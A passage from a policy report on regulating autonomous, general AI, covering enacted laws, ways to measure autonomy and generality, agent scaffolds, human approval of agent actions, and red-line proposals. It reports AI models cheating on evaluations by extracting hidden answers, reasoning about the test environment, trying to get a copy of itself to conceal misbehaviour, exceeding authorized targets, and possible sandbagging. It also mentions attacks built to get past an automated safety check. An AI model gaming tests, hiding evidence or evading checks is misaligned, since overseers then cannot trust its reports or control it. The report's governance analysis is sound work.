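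Strict liability would spare victims from proving that the developer was careless, but they would also have to prove that its system caused the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself found evidence that its agents were involved. The victim of a less forthcoming company might never learn whom to sue. Causation is even harder to prove when a person acts on a model's advice. Aguirre expects the safe harbors to encourage good record-keeping, since developers would need records to claim them. But a developer that doesn't expect to qualify would have less reason to keep evidence that could be used against it. Legislators could require every developer to keep logs, or have courts presume causation when logs are missing.

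### What enacted laws use instead

By October 2026 the EU and three American states had enacted laws covering the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws sorts systems into tiers by autonomy.

| Law | Status | What triggers the main duties | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, with some duties starting later | How people use the system; for general-purpose models, systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | One of several factors in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
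| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | A general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | The same |

The EU's law mostly grades uses of AI. It bans some, regulates high-risk ones and requires only transparency, or nothing, for the rest. A chatbot that screens job applicants therefore falls under heavier rules than the same chatbot suggesting recipes. An annex to the law comes closer to the triad than anything else in the four laws. It lists factors for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, including the model's ability to learn new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.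 But the law doesn't set a series of stricter tiers for more autonomous models. Aguirre objects that the Act doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it restricts their deployment in the EU without preventing their development. The Act also exempts military AI.

The American laws closely resemble one another. California's came first, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois followed in July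 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how this approach differs from Aguirre's. The law applies to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and built with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It therefore tests for generality directly and uses compute as a rough substitute for intelligence. Autonomy matters mainly in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve a cyberattack carried out with "no meaningful human oversight", or a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer must explain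 how it assesses and manages these risks, but its duties are the same whether it sells the model as a chat assistant or as an agent.

The three state laws would exempt AlphaFold and a self-driving car that runs on a narrow model. They would cover the chat assistant and the coding agent if their model had used enough compute. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also the highest that Aguirre could set for his safe harbor for small systems. Only a handful of models now exceed it, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

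New York's law also differs greatly from Aguirre's liability scheme. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. The law leaves existing legal remedies in place but gives victims no new right to sue over violations. It also expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible, whereas joint and several liability would let a victim collect in full without settling that question first.

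The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes somewhat closer to RT-2. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, whereas Aguirre's RT-2 auditors would test the system itself. An RT-2 system's developer would also have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level.

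None of the state laws covers the narrow virology system either, even though all three treat expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges part of this gap, warning that general models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

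## How autonomy and generality could be measured

A law against autonomous, general AI needs a test that different inspectors would score the same way. The EU's AI Act doesn't supply one for autonomy. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that the Act describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which leaves open how much independence would be too much.

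Researchers disagree about what to measure when grading autonomy. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some grade it by how well an agent performs tasks, some by the agent's role and others by the user's role. These methods can give the same product very different grades. A coding agent that could work alone for hours but asks permission before every change is highly autonomous if graded by performance, but barely autonomous if graded by the user's role.

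### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The group has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. It uses estimates for the rest.

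METR then connects the model to a scaffold, tries it on a small practice set and fixes any spurious failures. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people decide how to score them. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

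p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.6, so the model would still complete roughly 40% of 24-hour tasks. A law that set a limit in hours without naming a success rate would leave a tenfold ambiguity.

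The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to be how long the agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The test therefore shows what a model could do unsupervised, but does not measure how closely customers supervise it. This makes it useful for the part of Aguirre's definition that covers systems someone could easily make autonomous.

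METR's time horizon measure is much less useful outside software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and its tasks are better defined than most real jobs. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter research tasks than METR's chart suggests. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

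### The role left to the human

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something a developer chooses and define five levels by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs everything, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
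| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

One model can work at any of these levels. Suppose a user asks for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it finds the literature, chooses the data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts the five levels.

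Feng and colleagues propose using an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level of autonomy. The evaluator picks a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is level 5. If not, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

An agent may need help in this procedure because its developer built in a stop for approval, or because it isn't good enough to manage alone. The levels are supposed to separate these two reasons, but the procedure doesn't distinguish them. An agent that needs help for the second reason could move up a level after a model upgrade, even if nobody changed its controls. A higher pass mark also makes the same agent look less autonomous.

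A legislator would also have to change the definition of "user". Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, so an agent could qualify for level 1 with no person involved. Even a human user may approve everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues note that a level-4 agent that can make money after one simple approval poses risks similar to those of a level-5 agent that does so without approval.

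### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues tried to grade autonomy without running the agent. They read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and gave each a low, middle or high grade on five attributes:

- the actions the agent can take;
- the environment it runs in;
- how the software coordinates its steps;
- when it consults a human;
- what its users can observe.

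Some of these grades depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, a developer can set "human_input_mode" to "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, separated from the rest of the computer. Eight of the ten applications got the high grade for actions, and seven got the high grade because they never consult the user.

The study also measured agreement among its three raters using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The overall value was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial. Agreement was highest on coordination (0.67) and human involvement (0.65) and lowest on actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools and other frameworks. Such low agreement on actions would be a problem for inspectors enforcing a law that restricts what agents may do unsupervised.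 Ten applications are too few to tell whether trained inspectors would agree more.

Code inspection is cheap and safe, but it misses behavior that appears only when an agent runs. Before OpenAI's July test, for example, an inspector would probably have graded the agents' sandboxes as constrained.

### Tests of generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed test of generality. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. The test covers ten domains of intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

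| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Evaluators grade the answers by hand against descriptions of each task. This lets them use new questions, which helps when a developer has trained its model on the old ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that graders may give different scores. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and zero on long-term memory, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

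Even the method of averaging can change a score substantially. On the four parts of reading and writing, GPT-4 scored 0, 67, 100 and 33. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that the usual weighted average of these scores is 60, while a weighted geometric mean, which is lowered more by very low scores, is 16. If a law set its threshold at 50, GPT-4 would be above it under the first formula and below it under the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evaluators should disclose how they adapt the tests, weight the parts and certify the result, even though the underlying psychology is well established.

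A developer can also easily lower the total score without making a system safer. If OpenAI had removed GPT-5's vision and hearing, the model's score would have dropped from 57% to 47% or less, with its knowledge, mathematics and reasoning intact. A regulator would do better to set limits on particular domains, after deciding which ones matter for control.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give an agent separate grades from 0 to 5 for autonomy, generality, goal complexity and "efficacy", meaning how much it can change its surroundings. They do not combine the grades into a total. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 for both.

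With these grades, a regulator could restrict combinations of high scores without having to call each property in the triad simply strong or weak. But the grades are the researchers' judgments, and the paper gives no standard set of tasks for checking them. ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 3 for generality. The next grade requires success across "the majority" of human cognitive domains, so inspectors would first need an agreed list of domains. A system's grades also change with its tools and deployment.

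### Applying a 24-hour limit to GPT-5.6 Sol

A law could forbid any model whose 50% time horizon is above 24 hours, but a model may cheat on the tests used to measure it. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

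METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Unlawful |

Every row uses the same model and the same answers, so only the scoring rule differs, and there is a case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and makes sense if the law is about how well a model does honest work. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing what it would have done otherwise, but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success makes sense if the law is meant to restrict the abilities that worry supporters of tool AI, because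 a model that breaks out of its instructions to reach a goal has shown some of them. However, finding an answer key doesn't prove that the model could do 270 hours of work.

Even with an agreed scoring rule, whether the model is lawful would depend on who has the burden of proof. METR's standard method gives a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the true figure could be above or below the 24-hour limit. The model would be lawful if a regulator had to show with 95% confidence that it was above the limit, but unlawful if OpenAI had to show with the same confidence that it was below. The burden of proof would also decide the result if both sides discarded the cheating runs.

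METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a poor basis for a prosecution. OpenAI also had a contractual right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

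A 24-hour limit would also be hard to apply because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it used. The uncertainty ranges were already wide for models without such an obvious cheating problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in late 2025, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert, so that model couldn't be placed confidently above or below 24 hours.

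### Why scores are unstable

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failure may mean only that the tester didn't try hard enough. Better instructions, a larger reasoning budget or a different scaffold can raise a score, so METR adjusts its setup for each model. An inspector with less time or skill might certify a model as weak, and customers might later find that it is more capable.

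A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. If it had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions, it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Neither finding shows that the model lowered its scores. METR was partly reassured that the misbehavior was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

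Developers could get a low score more simply by training for one. A company facing a 24-hour limit could leave long software tasks out of training, or teach the model to give up on anything that resembles METR's tasks. Leaving out long tasks might make the model less autonomous, but teaching it to give up would lower the score without removing the ability. Volkswagen similarly equipped its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

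Tests also quickly become too easy to measure new models precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses another set of tasks to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had predicted in 2026 that models' time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came so close to the top of the test that they could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure.

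Replacing an outdated test can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed, so a law would need to say whether a product that was legal under the old test stays legal under the new one. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March. An increase as large as GPT-5's would put a model with a 16-hour horizon over a 24-hour limit.

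### Margins, several tests and the burden of proof

One reply is to set the limit well below the level that legislators consider dangerous, with a margin based on measurement error. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about five times the central estimate, so to be reasonably confident that a similar model is below 24 hours, a regulator would have to cap the central estimate at about 5 hours. That would forbid Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model with an estimate of about 5.9 hours. If horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, they would grow fivefold in a little over nine months. A margin can allow for random error, but it offers little protection against a model that underperforms by an unknown amount.

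Another reply is to use several tests that complement one another. Code inspection shows what an agent has permission to do, an assisted evaluation shows when it stops for a person, and the time horizon shows what its model could do if someone removed those stops. It is also harder to train a model to do badly on all of these tests than on one.

Good tests can disagree. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents paid projects from fields such as architecture and video game development. The best agent fully automated only 2.5% of them, while METR put GPT-5's time horizon at over two hours. These results can both be correct, since they concern different work. But lawmakers would have to decide whether to forbid a system that exceeds the limit on any one test or only a system that exceeds it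 on all of them. The first rule would ban more harmless products, and the second would let a developer avoid the ban if its system scored below the limit on a single test.

The strongest reply is to make the developer prove that its system is permitted. Feng and colleagues suggest an "autonomy case", modeled on a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that an agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. An independent body would then run private tests and certify the agent for a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained a new tool or its environment changed. In the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI couldn't benefit from the confusion its model's cheating had caused, and would have a reason to pay for better tests.

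The drawback is that models whose abilities can't be measured reliably are in effect banned. If no test is reliable above 16 hours, no developer can use one to show that a model is at 20 hours and therefore legal, so the limit is really 16 hours or less. Companies would also still know more about their models than inspectors do. METR says that ordinary pre-release tests can't determine whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

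## Software that turns a tool model into an agent

A test of autonomy measures a model together with its scaffold, and a scaffold can be very simple. A basic loop that runs a coding agent's commands takes a few dozen lines of code. The program sends the model the goal, a list of tools it can request, and the format for requests. After running a tool, the program adds the model's reply and the result to the text so far and sends it all back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost. Commercial products add a lot more code for memory, permissions and error recovery, but they use the same loop. If the program instead showed each command to a person to run, the same model would be a tool that gives advice.

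Some products work as both tools and agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and graded them on the five-level scale from operator to observer. In a single product, ordinary chat can be at level 1 while a "deep research" mode is at levels 3 to 5.

### How much the software matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the aim by making moves, and score higher if they use fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, gives the model's scores with two harnesses (a harness is the scaffold used in a test).

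| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. The best run with this harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model used the Standard harness.

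OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

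The model played alone in all of these tests, so they show that better memory makes an agent more competent, but not that it makes a passive model active. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much real work. Even so, Astra's scores with the Standard harness badly understate what customers could build with the model.

Outside companies may be able to get similar gains. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure and needs independent confirmation. A model can also write some of the software itself. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness that let it run code, the model built map readers, search programs and planners for each game.

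Researchers tried to measure such gains well before these products existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements that developers make after a model's main training, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They estimated how much more training compute would have been needed to get the same improvement from each. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. For example, Toolformer, a small model with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used for Toolformer's original training.

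These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers instead of running experiments. Many of the gains applied only to particular tasks, and some of the methods were expensive to run. A scaffold called LATS improved performance on a coding test by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but it made the model about 80 times as expensive to use. The ARC-AGI-3 results are much newer, but nobody has estimated the equivalent increase in training compute, so it is hard to tell whether scaffolds now matter more than they did in 2023.

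### Four targets for a rule

A regulator who wants to allow tools but restrict agents could aim a rule at any of four things.

| Target | Who is responsible | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could become | The company that trained it | The model's performance on long tasks in the best available scaffolds |
| The configuration in use | The seller for the options it offers, and the customer for the settings it chooses | Permissions, time limits, approval settings and logs |
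| The assembled agent | Whoever connected the model to its tools | The scaffold's code, the accounts it can use, and tests of the whole product |
| The model's training | The company that trained it | Whether the model refuses to act as an agent, even after someone tries to remove the refusal |

### Judging a model by what it could become

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes any system that "can easily be made to" work without significant human oversight, and his safe harbor for passive systems requires them to stay passive "even under modest modification". Under this wording, a company couldn't escape the rule by leaving its customers to write the loop. Regulators would also have few companies to inspect, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

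But those families also power ordinary chatbots. Under the clause, nearly every strong general model would therefore count as autonomous, even one sold only to answer questions. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, although hobbyists were using a program called AutoGPT to run it in a loop in 2023. He probably means that GPT-4 failed at most long tasks even in a loop. If so, a model could become legally autonomous by getting better at long tasks, whatever its maker intended.

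The law would also have to define "easily". Suppose it meant at less than 1% of the cost of training the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, which would put the limit at $500,000. Most of the improvements they studied needed less than 1% of the training cost. Even a $5,000 limit would cover a basic loop, which needs no extra training. The law would also have to consider who modifies the model. A company that offered its model only through a chat window, with no way for other programs to connect to it, could argue that customers can't easily build an agent. But it would lose the business of every company that builds software on its models.

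Someone may also invent a better scaffold after a regulator has approved a model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures apply below the level of capability considered dangerous. This makes sense for duties such as security and testing, but if the measure is a ban, a buffer would forbid even more chatbots. Aguirre's clause is more useful as a reason to test a model in strong scaffolds than as a reason to forbid it.

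### Permissions, running time and settings

A rule about configuration could allow a chatbot and restrict an agent that runs overnight on the same weights. Permissions are the most promising part of such a rule, if ordinary code enforces them. An instruction not to delete files works only if the model follows it, whereas a scaffold that can't delete files prevents deletion whatever the model outputs. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also want developers to enforce minimal permissions outside the model. Such limits can still fail if the code has flaws, as OpenAI's did in July.

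A limit on running time is easier to evade. A user can have the agent summarize its work just before the limit, then start another agent from the summary. Regulators could count hours per task instead of per session, but they would have to decide when one task ends and another begins.

The larger difficulty is that customers control many of the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the coding agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An inspector who looked only at the product as Anthropic shipped it would have missed these changes.

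Sellers could help enforce the rule when they run the model on their own servers. The loop sends them the history at every step, so they can see what tools the agent is using. They can also check the timing, because a person can't have reviewed a command if its result comes back half a second after the model produced it. This would require sellers to monitor their customers closely, and it wouldn't work for models that customers download and run themselves.

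Some rules would not require monitoring customers. For example, a regulator could require a working stop control and check for it before a product went on sale. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four others, even though those four work autonomously. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not step in during a task.

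### When approval becomes a click

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how users approve its coding agent's actions, though it did so to defend its decision to ask for approval less often. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers caught. Requiring approval from both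 a person and the automated check would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a hospital's database might read more carefully than they did. But the decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

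In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new coding sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced a similar change for most Claude apps. This is awkward for supporters of a tool-only rule. Less human oversight makes the product more autonomous by Aguirre's definition, but the change also appears to make it safer, based on the company's figures. A law requiring a person to approve every command might provide very little real control.

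Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the automated check. After Anthropic improved the check, it still missed 7% of them. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live product.

Human approval is most likely to be a meaningful check when people face few decisions, understand what they are approving and have time to refuse. The same users who reject only 3% of individual actions reject 39% of the agent's plans. A rule could require a person to approve the plan and any irreversible step, such as a payment, and leave routine commands to an automated check. Inspectors could test reviewers by planting dangerous requests, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If a company's reviewers caught only 5% of the dangerous requests, a regulator shouldn't count their approvals as human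 oversight.

Users can also control an agent by watching it and interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This doesn't work when an agent runs unattended, such as overnight.

### Responsibility for the assembled agent

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says they fall under the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

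Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system. The model maker has duties for the model, the agent's provider has duties for the system, and a business that uses the agent may also have duties. Because the Act classifies systems mostly by how they are used, generally only the transparency duties apply to a coding agent, even one that can run code on a company's servers. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, while the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

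The division also affects who enforces the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions when one company provides both the model and the system. National authorities cover most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would normally supervise Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot that uses OpenAI's models.

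Nannini and colleagues think the provider's first task is to list everything the agent can do to the outside world, along with the systems and data it connects to and the people it affects. An inspector could start from the same list. The agent's builder is better placed to write it than the model maker, who may not know what tools the builder has added.

But the builder may not know enough either. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agents its customers set up, and those customers can't inspect the underlying model. Joint and several liability wouldn't give any of these companies the missing information. The builder may also be one person who wrote a few dozen lines of code, and an inspector is unlikely to find that person.

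Published safety information is sparse even for well-known agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents. Their index covers products available at the end of 2025 and relies on public information, so companies may have tested more than they disclosed. A law could require companies to publish a safety report on the whole agent before selling it.

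### Training models to refuse

A developer could also train a model not to act as an agent, or to stay within its limits when it does. OpenAI reports progress on staying within limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is still an agent, though, and the result is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, because this is the company's own test and covers only one known kind of failure.

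Training a model to refuse the role altogether is harder, because each step of the loop can look like an ordinary question. A student might paste in an error message and ask which command to run next, and a scaffold can send the same text. A model that refused such questions would be a poor programming tutor, but if it answered them, the scaffold could run the command and continue.

People can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Toolformer learned to use tools with about 0.1% of its original training compute, and restoring an ability that a developer has only suppressed might take even less. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to let customers retrain the model this way. Aguirre warns in Keep The Future Human that if a company releases the weights, users can probably remove any built-in safety measures.

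## Bans on self-improving, self-replicating and unbounded AI

A rule about how a model behaves when it is sold won't protect anyone for long if users can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Several proposals therefore ban particular abilities and activities in any product. Under such a ban, a coding agent could still repair payment pages, but it could not design its own successor or copy itself onto someone else's servers.

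### ControlAI's four prohibitions

*A Narrow Path* sets four conditions for its opening stage, Phase 0, which consists mostly of national laws. ControlAI restated the conditions to the White House in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). Miotti, the plan's lead author, gives the reasons for them in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

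- AI may not improve AI. A system that strengthens itself or builds a stronger successor can outgrow any limit people have set, and at machine speed nobody could follow what was happening.
- AI may not be capable of breaking out of its environment. Miotti compares this to a jail cell, which is useless if the prisoner can open the door. ControlAI would let a regulator forbid access to outside systems even when someone had authorized it.
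- AI may not be unbounded. A developer must know beforehand what the system can't do, as an engineer knows how much traffic a bridge will bear before anyone builds it.
- AI may not surpass human intelligence at general tasks. This is the outcome the whole plan exists to prevent.

The last condition limits general capability, and the plan would enforce it mainly by licensing large training runs. Miotti also wants other defenses because compute is only a proxy for intelligence.

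### The Beijing red lines and the Global Call

Seven months before ControlAI's plan, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as improvement. It also rules out AI that unduly increases its own power or substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction. According to Silicon UK, the other red lines cover autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and AI that deceives its creators about whether it would cross a line.

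The Beijing rule is much looser than the one in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* because of its wording on approval. It would let a company use one model to build a better one if staff approved and helped with every step. *A Narrow Path* would ban this, even with approval, if the model's role were large enough.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggests candidates, such as autonomous replication and the use of AI in nuclear warfare, but doesn't set a fixed list. A roundtable in Athens that December tried to be more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) names seven areas, including loss of control and children's safety, but says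 the specific red lines it records did not have full consensus.

### How much AI research Claude may do

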